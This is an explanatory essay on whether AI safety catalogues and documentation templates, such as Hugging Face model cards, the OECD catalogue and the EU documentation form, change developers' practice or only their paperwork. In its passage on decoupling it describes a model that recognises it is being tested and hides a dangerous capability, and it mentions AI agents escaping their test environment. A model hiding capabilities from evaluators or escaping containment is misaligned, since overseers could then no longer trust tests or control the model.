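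The exchange sets a demanding standard for claims about AI. A critic's estimate of a better method's advantage may shrink when others measure it, as Dvorak's did, so the comparison should come from people with no stake in the rival method and should include the time and money needed to switch. If a curator or regulator dropped a method and most users left within a year without complaint, that would suggest they had kept using it because others did. The old rules requiring regular password changes are a better place to look for this pattern than most AI methods, which haven't been around long enough.

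### What the work on AI establishes

AI researchers have examined this problem most closely in benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI evaluation, reports that new benchmarks have trouble competing with well-cited ones. Researchers are expected to report results on the dominant benchmarks even when a more specific one would suit the task better. This is close to Arthur's mechanism, since a score is more useful when others have published scores on the same test.

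*Position* (2026) comes closer to showing that people ignore a known improvement. It notes that many benchmarks stop separating good models from better ones, but researchers keep using them to rank models. Better statistical methods for comparing models have been available since at least 2006, yet most benchmarks still omit statistical significance. One possible reason is that researchers rely on one another's choices. Another is that they may dislike a method that would turn their claimed improvement into a tie.

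Other findings fit lock-in less well. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) warns that shared benchmarks steer research towards whatever they measure. It reports a Gini coefficient of 0.889, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (total concentration), but this measures how unevenly benchmark creation is spread across countries, not whether better benchmarks lost out. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of benchmarks, found that safety testing is fragmented, with papers using the same name, such as "safety score", for measures with different judges, calculations and assumptions about attackers. If the field had locked in one method, these measures wouldn't differ so much. It may have locked in the names, which would be worse, because readers would assume that results are comparable when they aren't.

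The broader claims about AI rest mainly on analogy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that early technical and governance choices leave "foundational imprints" on later AI, and supports this with general theory and the history of other technologies. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that training, peer review and funding keep scientists working within established frameworks. These pressures would also apply to safety researchers, but Mabrok illustrates them with historical cases and doesn't measure how much better the neglected alternatives would have been.

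In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) surveyed governance tools published by governments and international bodies and found that many lacked meaningful oversight or quality assessment, which could give users false confidence. This supports the claim that weak methods get into official collections, but it doesn't show that they stay there because others use them.

A related argument draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. She described how an organisation's standards slip through the normalisation of deviance, in which people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and the breach gradually becomes normal. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026)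 compare *Challenger* with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They find the same four conditions in AI companies: pressure to release, false assurance from past success, poor flow of safety information and weakening independent oversight.

The second condition bears most directly on catalogues. Barkett and colleagues argue that when a model passes its tests and its release causes no visible harm, people take this as confirmation that both the model and the tests are sound. A weak test can thus acquire a good record through luck, and a curator who asks for evidence of real use may accept that record. They also cite Arthur and David for the claim that, where no mature standard exists, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. The first catalogue of "best practice" might then simply record what companies had done without causing visible harm.

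Normalisation is the gradual loosening of a standard that should hold, which makes it a different problem from lock-in, where a method stays the same when it should change. A fixed public text could even slow the loosening by letting outsiders compare conduct against it, although NASA's standards loosened while mature procedures were in place.

Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because they were well documented by investigators, and accept that the cases can't show how often such conditions end in failure. A fair test would include organisations that worked under the same pressures and had no disaster. On AI, they concede that "consistency is not proof", since departing safety staff and repeatedly revised safety policies fit their account but also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They propose examining successive versions of developers' safety frameworks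 and model cards to see what prompted each change. Revisions that follow new safety information and tighten or clarify thresholds would suggest learning, while revisions that follow competitors' moves and grow more permissive would suggest slipping standards. The published versions already allow such a study, but Barkett and colleagues leave it to future work.

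## The case that catalogues change paperwork more than practice

Lock-in does harm only if organisations actually use the methods that catalogues list. People who hold the third view doubt that many do, because customers and regulators mostly see documents. Sociologists made this argument about schools, hospitals and personnel departments long before model cards existed.

### Why organisations adopt rules they don't follow

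Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations keep acquiring formal policies and departments that have little to do with their daily work because these give them legitimacy. Investors, insurers and courts see an organisation with the expected policies as responsible rather than negligent, whether or not the policies work. Meyer and Rowan call such rules myths, because people assume they are valuable without checking. Companies need No Smoking signs "regardless of their enforcement", to avoid charges of negligence. They also commission economic analyses that perhaps nobody reads. If a plan fails, managers can cite the analysis as proof that they were careful.

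Following every such rule would be expensive. General rules fit particular cases badly, and rules from different sources conflict. A company that refused to adopt the rules, or openly admitted to ignoring them, would lose the legitimacy it wanted. Meyer and Rowan argue that it usually keeps the policy, lets staff work as they see fit and avoids inspecting the results too closely. Accrediting agencies and other outsiders often go along with this, since accepting a credential is easier than checking the work. None of this requires anyone to be dishonest, and Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether the arrangement is bad overall.

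They expect decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect a car more easily than they can tell whether a school has educated its pupils. AI safety includes both kinds of result. A buyer can count how often a screening tool selects women, but can hardly check whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Documents about rare and severe dangers are therefore probably the easiest to decouple from the work they describe.

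Repositories also make it easier to adopt a practice for show. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the building blocks of organisations lie "littered around the societal landscape", ready for anyone to assemble, and a safety template fits that description. The main argument for repositories is that they make practices easy to copy, but this helps organisations that only want to look safe as much as those that intend to follow the practice.

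DiMaggio and Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), explained why organisations in one field come to look alike. They identified three pressures:

- Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Stanford Graduate School of Business, in *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, recounts their example of WNET, a New York public television station that lost government money under the Reagan administration and had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. A state law that names the NIST AI RMF puts similar pressure on developers.
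- Mimetic pressure, or imitation, comes from uncertainty. A start-up that can't tell which safety tests work may copy the headings of a larger rival's report.
- Normative pressure comes from the professions. Safety staff who took the same courses and move between companies are likely to bring the same templates with them.

These pressures operate whether or not a practice works, so wide adoption is poor evidence that it does. Meyer and Rowan predicted that organisations in the same industry would have similar formal structures but quite different actual practices. If they are right, two developers with near-identical safety documents could be doing very different amounts of testing. But their paper is theoretical and proposes studies for others to run. It gives a reason to look for this decoupling of paperwork from practice in AI companies, but doesn't establish that it is common there.

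### Two ways for a policy to fail

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy doesn't produce the intended result.

NIST's lapsed promise of regular updates to its Playbook is a mild example of policy–practice decoupling. A more serious case would be a developer that releases a model before testers have finished the pre-release tests its safety framework requires.

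Means–ends decoupling would occur if a developer ran every test on time and was ready to hold back any model that failed, but the model recognised that it was being tested and hid a dangerous capability. The developer would have done what the policy required, and the danger would be the same as before. The escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment in July 2026 is close to a real example, although if the company built the environment carelessly, the escape was partly a failure to carry out the policy.

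Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling, in which organisations follow policies that have only a weak or uncertain link to their goals, is the more common and more consequential form of decoupling today because organisations face growing pressure to do what their policies say. Where nobody knows how well an activity serves its goal, monitoring it tends to complicate internal structures, prompt constant reform and draw resources away from the main task. An auditor who confirms that a developer ran every listed test could therefore close the gap between policy and practice without making the model safer. The tests would also take up staff time that could have gone into looking for unlisted dangers.

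*Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams* describes a study of a checklist for emergency patients with urinary catheters, which can cause infections. After hospital staff began using the checklist, the share of catheters with a doctor's written order rose from 43% to 63%. Appropriate use of catheters also increased, but not by a statistically significant amount, and staff recorded a reason for the catheter no more often than before. The reviewers rated the study as having a high risk of bias, so it is only weak evidence that checklists change paperwork more than practice.

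### When courts accept the paperwork

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, argued that US courts often don't examine what a company actually did, which would make decoupling less risky. Civil rights law banned employers from discriminating but was vague about how to comply. Employers responded with grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal evaluations. Personnel staff and lawyers came to treat these as signs of compliance, and eventually judges did too. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law regulates end up shaping what it requires.

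Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the idea in *When organizations rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. Judges were most likely to do so when the employees bringing the case had little power, and when the legal question turned on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motives.

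*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample to see who won. It counted a judge as deferring if the judge never asked whether a policy was adequate, called it adequate despite plain evidence to the contrary, or accepted that it was deficient and relied on it anyway. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employer's harassment policy required a woman to complain first to her supervisor, the man she accused, and failed to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged this but still ruled for the employer, because "any reasonable policy will do".

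Each policy or procedure that a judge accepted without scrutiny was associated with a drop of about two thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. Each one that a judge examined and found adequate was associated with a drop of about 70%, so an unexamined policy helped the employer almost as much as an approved one. Judges also accepted nearly twice as many without scrutiny as they examined and found adequate.

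A judge who has already decided for the employer may cite the policy as a justification, so these figures don't show that deference caused employers to win. Krieger and colleagues accept this but doubt that it fully explains the association between deference and employer wins. The association was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It was also about as strong in rulings on whether to end a case before trial, where judges are not allowed to draw inferences in the employer's favour.

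The evidence comes from American employment law in the last century. The closest parallel in AI would be a dispute about whether a developer took reasonable care, and negligence law has its own rules on industry standards. Judges and juries can't observe care directly, and they may find a completed risk framework easier to assess than the testing behind it. A company that expected this would have less reason to spend money on making the tests work.

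### The surgical checklist

The surgical safety checklist is the clearest test of what happens when many organisations copy one listed practice. The World Health Organization introduced the 19-item list to improve communication within surgical teams and make sure they take basic precautions, such as giving antibiotics on time. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) studied a programme to introduce it at eight hospitals, from Toronto and Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Ontario then encouraged all its hospitals to adopt checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared patients' outcomes in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted one.

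| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| How the checklist arrived | A programme that was itself under study | A policy of universal adoption |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Any complication, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither Ontario change was statistically significant, but the checklist may still have had an effect. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* gives the Ontario sample as 109,341 patients before and 106,360 after. A rough calculation from those numbers puts the true change in deaths between a fall of nearly a fifth and a very slight rise. If the measured difference was real, about 64 fewer patients died in three months, which would make the checklist well worth using. However, the Ontario figures rule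 out anything like the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals.

One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams ticked the boxes without doing what the list required. Urbach and colleagues asked hospitals when they had adopted a checklist and took patients' outcomes from administrative records, so they couldn't see what happened in operating theatres. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote in an accompanying editorial that self-reported compliance of 100% was unlikely. If Leape was right, this was large-scale policy–practice decoupling.

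The Ontario hospitals may also have had less to gain from the checklist. Their death rate beforehand was already less than half that of the eight hospitals, and some of their teams may already have been taking the listed precautions. Three months is also a short time to change how surgeons and nurses talk to each other. Doctors who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the study's method and conclusions in a reply published by Longwoods, though they had an obvious stake in the result.

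Alternatively, the first study may have overstated the benefit. It compared each hospital with itself at an earlier date, so any other improvement in the meantime would have counted in the checklist's favour, including the extra care people take when they know someone is measuring their results. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* points out that deaths fell even though teams didn't complete every item. This led to a debate about whether the list itself or the change in culture that came with it had helped. If it was the culture, a hospital that copied only the list would have missed the useful part. The same could happen with AI safety catalogues, since a test procedure is much easier to copy than the attention its first users gave it.

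Later results vary widely. A review of 25 studies has its conclusion in its title, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links use of an adapted checklist to 62% lower mortality. It also cites an Australian study in which deaths fell by 23%, and an Italian one in which deaths within 90 days of surgery fell by 27% but deaths within 30 days did not change. The 62% figure could overstate the checklist's effect, because teams may complete a checklist more often in routine operations than in emergencies, where more patients die.

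Meyer and Rowan would expect this spread of results if hospitals had the same form and used it differently, but weak study designs would also produce it. None of the 13 studies in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* was a randomised trial. The checklist probably helps where teams use it seriously, but the Ontario result alone doesn't show whether teams used it poorly or its true effect is small.

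### How a policy adopted for show can become real

Critics of the decoupling view reply that it treats what happens in the first few months as permanent. Suppose a company appoints a head of AI safety mainly to reassure customers. To complete the company's safety report, the new head has to ask engineers for test results, and finds that they never ran some of the tests. A year later the head has a staff, a budget and enough standing to object to a release. Meyer and Rowan themselves noted that units inside an organisation gain power when they do well on ceremonial measures. Other sociologists have described employees who took a symbolic job seriously until the organisation carried out the policy in full.

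A written policy also gives outsiders something to hold the organisation to. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), which Krieger and colleagues discuss, an employer said that its rule against nepotism prevented it from promoting a woman whose husband worked there. The rule became evidence for the woman, because the court found that the promotion wouldn't have broken it, and because the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there. Similarly, a developer that publishes a commitment to test for a particular danger makes it easier for a journalist or a former employee to show that it didn't run the test.

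How often this happens is unclear. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research in which employers that were accountable for specific hiring and promotion goals increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and evaluations did little. A policy seems more likely to change practice if it contains a commitment that someone else can check. Time alone may not make a policy effective, since judges became more willing over the decades to accept policies without examining them. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's later book, leaves it to future research to determine under what conditions symbolic structures become effective.

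### How decoupling differs from lock-in

If companies' policies are decoupled from their practice, the methods a catalogue lists, weak or strong, have little effect on what those companies do. Better entries would help if the problem were lock-in, where companies follow the weak methods listed, but they would make little difference to a company that ignores the entries it already cites.

Means–ends decoupling is harder to tell apart from lock-in, because in both cases a company may faithfully run a test that achieves little. Only lock-in requires that a better alternative exist.

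Replacing a weak test in a widely used catalogue with a clearly better one would help to show whether companies follow the catalogue or adopt its entries only on paper. Companies that follow it would start running the new test and find faults that the old one missed, while the others would only change the test's name in their reports. A researcher would need the companies' internal test records to tell the difference, because the published reports could look the same.

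## Whether a shared template changes what developers disclose: model cards

Model cards are a good first test of the three views because almost all the cards on Hugging Face are public and researchers can download them in bulk. The cards show what developers disclose, but they are only indirect evidence of what developers test.

### How the platform makes the card a default

According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the README file that the site displays as a model's page starts with a header of short labelled entries that software can read, followed by ordinary text. The header can list the licence, language, task, training datasets and base model (the existing model that the developer adapted). The site uses the header to let visitors filter models, to display the licence and to link related models. Many software libraries fill in some entries automatically when a developer uploads a model.

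Skipping the header therefore makes a model harder to find, but skipping the discussion of risks does not. Developers can add a tag that shows a warning before a model unsuitable for some audiences, but Hugging Face describes no header entry for known biases or failures.

For the text of a model card, Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* points developers to a button that fills the README with the template's headings and placeholders, and suggests that those who work with a coding agent let it write the card. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* marks several parts as optional, including the training procedure, the technical specifications and the societal impact assessment, where a developer would report tests for child safety or violent content. The section on bias, risks and limitations isn't marked optional, but this makes little difference because Hugging Face doesn't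 require a card at all.

The header specification reproduced in ND-CRANE's *Hugging Face Model Cards* uses the word "required" only in the block for evaluation results, which is optional. A developer who enters a score there must name the task, the dataset and the metric. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* describes a stricter check, in which a card uploaded through the library produces an error if it fails validation. Even so, one two-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face has an empty README under a warning about missing header data, and the site counted 38 downloads of it in a month.

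The template is also written for a larger team than most projects have. It assigns the sections to a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", someone such as a lawyer or sociologist who understands how technology affects society, though one person may fill several roles. In Hugging Face's *User Studies*, a survey of eight people, respondents found the sections on uses, limitations and risks the hardest to write. The company responded by offering ready-made text for the section on bias, risks and limitations, based on wording already used for popular models of the same type, with a default for models of unknown type. It then used its templates to generate cards for the 200 most-downloaded models.

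Hugging Face credits the ready-made text in its model card template with increasing the number of cards. But a paragraph on bias may now come from that template, so a reader can't tell whether the developer looked for bias in that particular model.

### What the cards contained in 2022

For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues collected the cards of all 55,280 models on the site in July 2022. Only 39.62% of the models had a card with anything in it. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 378 cards and sorted their contents under the headings of the 2018 format. They found a section on model details in 93.7% of the cards and one on training data or intended use in more than half, but 31% had a heading for intended use with nothing under it. Only one card (0.3%) covered ethical considerations.

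*What's documented in AI?* covers the same site in October 2022, when it had 74,970 models. About 42.8% of them had cards, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The study used software to identify each card's sections by keyword, and compared all 32,111 cards with the cards of the 100 most-downloaded models that had one.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
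| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The 17.4% figure for limitations is far above what Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found for ethical considerations and for caveats and recommendations, which was 0.3% each. Developers can hardly have changed that much in three months, so the difference probably comes from the definitions. Hugging Face suggests the combined heading "Intended uses & limitations" in its course, and someone sorting cards under the 2018 headings could well count that section as intended use.

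Popular models had fuller cards, but most of the top 100 still had no limitations section. Of those that had one, 89.2% included a disclaimer, such as that the model was not intended for production. A disclaimer may protect the developer, but readers learn little from it about how the model fails. The evaluation sections mostly gave overall scores, so developers had adopted the card more readily than its main purpose, which for Mitchell and colleagues was reporting results by group.

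The environmental sections give the best evidence that a default can change disclosure. Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 matched text inserted by AutoNLP or AutoTrain, two tools that build a model and write part of its card. The shares of cards with environmental and training sections were growing, while the share with each of the other sections was falling. Software can record carbon emissions or training settings without effort from the developer, which supports the claim that shared tools raise the minimum, but it can't record risks that nobody has investigated.

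The researchers also ran an experiment in which a team member from Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 fairly popular models that had no card or a very short one. The cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded them in two batches a week apart, and compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards it left unchanged.

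Downloads rose by 29.0% in the second batch of 16 models, with a plausible range of 10.6% to 47.5%. In the first batch of 26 they rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the comparison models. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch. This is unconvincing because Thanksgiving also fell within the three weeks after the second batch, and the comparison models were included to account for such events. The abstract of the journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), doesn't mention the experiment.

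If good cards attract users, developers have a commercial reason to write them. But the experiment can't separate the effect of a section on limitations from the effect of a clear description and working instructions. A rise in downloads also doesn't show that people chose more suitable models.

### Placeholders and automatic text

A heading can make a model card look complete even when the developer has written nothing under it. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues tried to correct for this by discarding placeholder text such as "More information needed" before counting. Of the 456,545 models they examined, all ready for use in June 2024, 15.9% documented an evaluation, 2.2% documented risks, and about 0.1% covered evaluation, risks and carbon emissions together.

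The 2.2% is a share of all the models they examined, with or without a card, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 17.4%. As a share of all models, the 2022 figure for limitations is about 7%. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the gap between 7% and 2.2% mainly to placeholders, though the two studies also used different samples and detection methods. A placeholder under a risk heading is a clear case of decoupling, and a careless researcher would count it as a disclosure.

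The cards that did contain something were more encouraging. Chakraborti and colleagues analysed about 7,100 models for which they had enough information. Among models of similar size, age, popularity and type of developer, the odds that developers documented risks were about 2.5 times as high if they also reported an evaluation. This suggests that some developers treat the card as a record of work they have done, although a conscientious developer might do both without either leading to the other.

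Competition, by contrast, seems to discourage developers from disclosing risks. On Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by their average score on six tests, higher-scoring models were less likely to document risks. Models one standard deviation higher in accuracy had about 53% lower odds of doing so. Only about 69 of the 789 models in this analysis (8.7%) documented risks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The direction makes sense, though, because developers got public credit on the leaderboard for accuracy but none for admitting a weakness.

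It is also unclear how much the weakest cards matter. Individuals had uploaded about 88% of the 456,545 models, and only 5.46% of all the models had been used to build an application on the site. A missing risk section on the card for a student's abandoned experiment probably harms nobody, but that card counts as much in these percentages as the card for a model used in a thousand products.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 67.04% of the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face had a card. The median card had 238 words and the shortest had 11 characters. When developers adapted one model from another, the new model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of adapted models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appeared in the cards of models that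 developers had trained further, but not in those of merged or compressed models, so particular software packages probably insert them.

A short card for an adapted model can be reasonable if it links to the parent model's longer one. But further training can weaken a model's safeguards, so the parent's test results may no longer apply. Terms of use can also get lost. The licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 pairs of parent and adapted models, mostly from a restrictive or commercial licence to one with fewer conditions or one written for open sharing. Some of these changes may have broken the parent's terms.

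The automatic cards therefore fit two of the views. They give readers the base model's name and some training settings when the page might otherwise have been blank. But the number of cards can keep growing without more people thinking about a model's risks.

### The most popular models in 2026

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models on January 11, 2026. These are general-purpose models whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download. Of the 500, 99.6% had a model card, 85.0% stated a licence, 75.2% had safety-specific fields, and 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses.

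Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related words a card contained. This is compatible with the 2022 finding that popular models had fuller cards, because that study compared the top 100 with the whole site. A sample of only the top 500 excludes most models without cards, which leaves less variation for popularity to explain.

Who developed the model mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety-related words, while cards for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, contained few. When Chae and colleagues grouped the cards by the similarity of their text, several developers' cards formed their own clusters. These clusters should be weaker if the shared template determined what people wrote. Large developers evidently follow house styles, which is evidence against lock-in of content. The header is harder to change because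 the site's search and links depend on it, and a developer who used a different format would lose both.

Chae and colleagues propose a replacement, a "safety card" with prompts that the older format lacks. One covers the model's heritage, because many developers now train a model on another model's text or use another model to judge its answers, and the new model may acquire the other's habits and blind spots. Other prompts cover how the model responded to specific kinds of misuse, such as a harmful request presented as role play. Readers can repeat these tests, so the results are more useful than the warning in many current cards that a model may generate harmful content.

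This doesn't yet establish lock-in, because the safety card may not be practical. It has eight numbered sections plus an introductory one, and Chae and colleagues haven't tested whether developers would complete it or whether it would help users make better choices. Developers already find the risk section of the existing template the hardest to write, so they might leave more placeholders in a longer one.

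### Why 39.62% and 99.6% are not a trend

The oldest and newest figures for model cards come from studies that counted different things, so they do not show that model cards went from a minority practice to a universal one in under four years.

| Study | Date | Models counted | Share with a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | All 55,280 | 39.62% |
| *What's documented in AI?* | October 2022 | All 74,970 | 42.8% |
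| Laufer and colleagues | 2025 | All 1.86 million | 67.04% |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | 500 most downloaded | 99.6% |

Most popular models probably had cards long before 2026, since models with cards already accounted for 90.5% of downloads in October 2022. Hugging Face had also generated cards for the 200 most-downloaded models. A fairer comparison uses the three studies of the whole site, which show the share of models with cards rising from about 40% to 67%. More developers now have models with some documentation, though automatic text accounts for part of the increase.

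The practice floor on Hugging Face was still no model card in 2025, as it had been in 2022, although a smaller share of models lacked one. None of these studies compares Hugging Face with a similar site that has no template, so they can't show how much of the increase the template caused.

### What keyword counts can show

The 75.2% with safety-specific fields is the least reliable of Chae and colleagues' figures because it appears to rest on a keyword search. They built the keyword list from NIST's generative AI profile, so they used one repository to measure another. Some of the keywords are very common. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so a card that mentions "multilingual capabilities" would count. It would also count towards information security. Instructions for setting up a Python environment would count towards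 environmental impacts. Chae and colleagues report that 256 of the 500 models mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear matters, but the true number is probably much lower.

Counts can also miss disclosures. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but its model cards and licences don't refer to it, so Chae and colleagues left it out. Including it would raise the share of models with a use policy from 21.2% to about 40%. Excluding it was reasonable, because a policy that users never see is hard to enforce, but the lower figure describes what the cards contain rather than the share of developers with a policy. A count based only on the cards can also miss detailed test results in a separate technical report that a card links to.

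A keyword search is more reliable when it finds nothing, because a card in English that contains none of the words on such a broad list almost certainly doesn't discuss safety. The result is therefore more reliable for the quarter of popular models without safety-specific fields than for the three quarters with them.

Reading the cards, as Lang Oreamuno and colleagues did, avoids most of these errors, but it is slow, and even a careful reader sees only what the developer wrote. The reader can't tell from a convincing account of a bias test whether someone ran the test well, or whether a bad result would have delayed the release. Researchers who study cards can therefore detect empty documentation, but they would mistake the more serious kind of decoupling, full documentation of poor work, for success.

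### Whether users ask for more

The medical evidence suggested that checklists work better when somebody checks the result and asks about the gaps. On Hugging Face, that job falls mainly to users, who can post questions on a model's discussion page. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models. Problems with access or licensing came up in 137 threads, difficulties with running a model in 121, the quality of documentation and example code in 72, and bias or content moderation in four.

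People who worry about bias may take their questions elsewhere. A hospital's lawyer, for example, is more likely to write to a supplier than to post on a forum full of questions about software errors. But a developer who read only this forum would conclude that users want working code and easier access, and would have little reason to spend a day on the risk section. This may help explain why that section stays empty even though the template has included it for years.

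### From model cards to system cards

The developers of the most capable models adopted the format early and then changed it. Ozoani and colleagues list OpenAI's model cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3 alongside a "preview system card" for DALL-E 2, the company's 2022 image generator. A system card covers the whole product, including the filters and access rules around the model, which makes sense when users can use the model only through the product.

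The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 kept the discussion of limitations and inappropriate uses. It added the results of red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave, along with tests for dangerous capabilities and a description of the safeguards. OpenAI made these additions in response to risks that had barely existed when Mitchell and colleagues wrote about smile detectors. The card was no longer organised around results for each demographic group, which were central to the 2018 format, and it grew from one or two pages to dozens. OpenAI's accompanying technical report withheld the model's size, the computing power used and how the company had built the training dataset, citing competition and safety.

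Google has stayed closer to the original template. Its *Explore a model card* describes documents that cover a model's inputs and outputs, its intended uses and limitations, and the types of training data and how Google filtered them.

This history is hard to reconcile with strong lock-in. OpenAI moved to a substantially different document within about four years of the original proposal, without a regulator forcing it to. The change did have a drawback that supporters of standard formats would predict. Omissions are harder to notice, and rival models are harder to compare, when each developer chooses its own headings.

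### The EU's documentation form

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, brings back a fixed set of headings. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. It contains a Model Documentation Form, which Chae and colleagues describe as intended to function as a model card. The form keeps the familiar entries on the model's basic properties, licence, intended uses and training data. It adds entries on how the developer obtained and selected the data, and on how much computing power and energy training used. Energy use is closely related to the subject that developers on Hugging Face covered least in 2022.

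The form has no separate heading for test results, so it has none for results by group. Chae and colleagues do list capabilities and limitations among the topics the documentation must cover, and a separate chapter of the code deals with safety testing for the most powerful models. The bigger change is the audience. Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards to be public, whereas the EU form is for regulators, who receive it on request, and for companies that build products on the model, who receive part of it. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing the form.

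Most models on Hugging Face fall outside these duties. The Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk. It presumes that risk above a training-compute threshold that few models reach. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Chae and colleagues note that a model card can often supply this information. A card with fairly little detail can therefore help a developer avoid the longer form. The law may raise the minimum level of disclosure for commercial models that few outsiders can inspect, but it does little for the hundreds of thousands of models with no card.

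### Whether large developers disclose more

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures what developers disclose, whatever format they use. It scores companies out of 100, with one point for each item they disclose about topics such as training data, computing power, testing and use. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in the 2025 edition.

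The rise in 2024 owed much to a change of method. The researchers asked each company for a report rather than only searching for public information, and companies disclosed new information on about 17 items each, on average. This resembles the medical experiment in which an expert wrote to authors about specific omissions. Companies had left this information out when a template gave them a blank section to fill in, but supplied it when researchers asked for it directly and then published a score.

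The researchers interpret the fall in 2025 as a real loss of transparency. However, the scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because they also replaced some indicators. The 2025 edition adds indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. It also covers companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Less disclosure, harder indicators and a different group of companies could each account for part of the 18-point fall.

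The same caution applies to the lowest score, which is a better guide to the least that developers disclose. It rose from 12 to 33, then fell to 14 in 2025. The two companies that scored 14, xAI and Midjourney, weren't in the 2024 edition, so the drop doesn't show that any company became more secretive. But a large developer could still release a major model in 2025 and disclose very little about it, seven years after the model card paper. IBM scored 95 in the same edition, so the low scores can't be due to the lack of a workable method.

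Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models after release and the effects of that use. The EU form covers training data and computing power, but developers don't have to publish it, so their scores on the index could stay low even if they all complied.

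## Whether catalogues screen out weak methods: the OECD catalogue and the four-fifths rule

People don't expect Hugging Face to have checked a model card, because the model's developer supplies the card. But a company that finds a bias test in an official tool catalogue could easily assume that someone has judged the test to be sound. The OECD's catalogue is a good place to check that assumption, because it is one of the largest, governments look to it for guidance, and the OECD publishes how it admits tools.

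### How a tool gets into the OECD catalogue

Anyone can submit to the OECD's catalogue, and the OECD also uses software to add popular AI projects from GitHub. The software measures popularity by stars, which users click to bookmark or applaud a project, and forks, which are copies developers make so they can change the code.

The OECD gives two different popularity thresholds on the same page. It first describes the GitHub tools as projects in the 99th percentile for stars and forks, but further down it puts the threshold at the 90th percentile for each AI principle, such as fairness or transparency. Out of 10,000 eligible projects, the first threshold would admit 100 and the second about 1,000. One of the two passages may be out of date.

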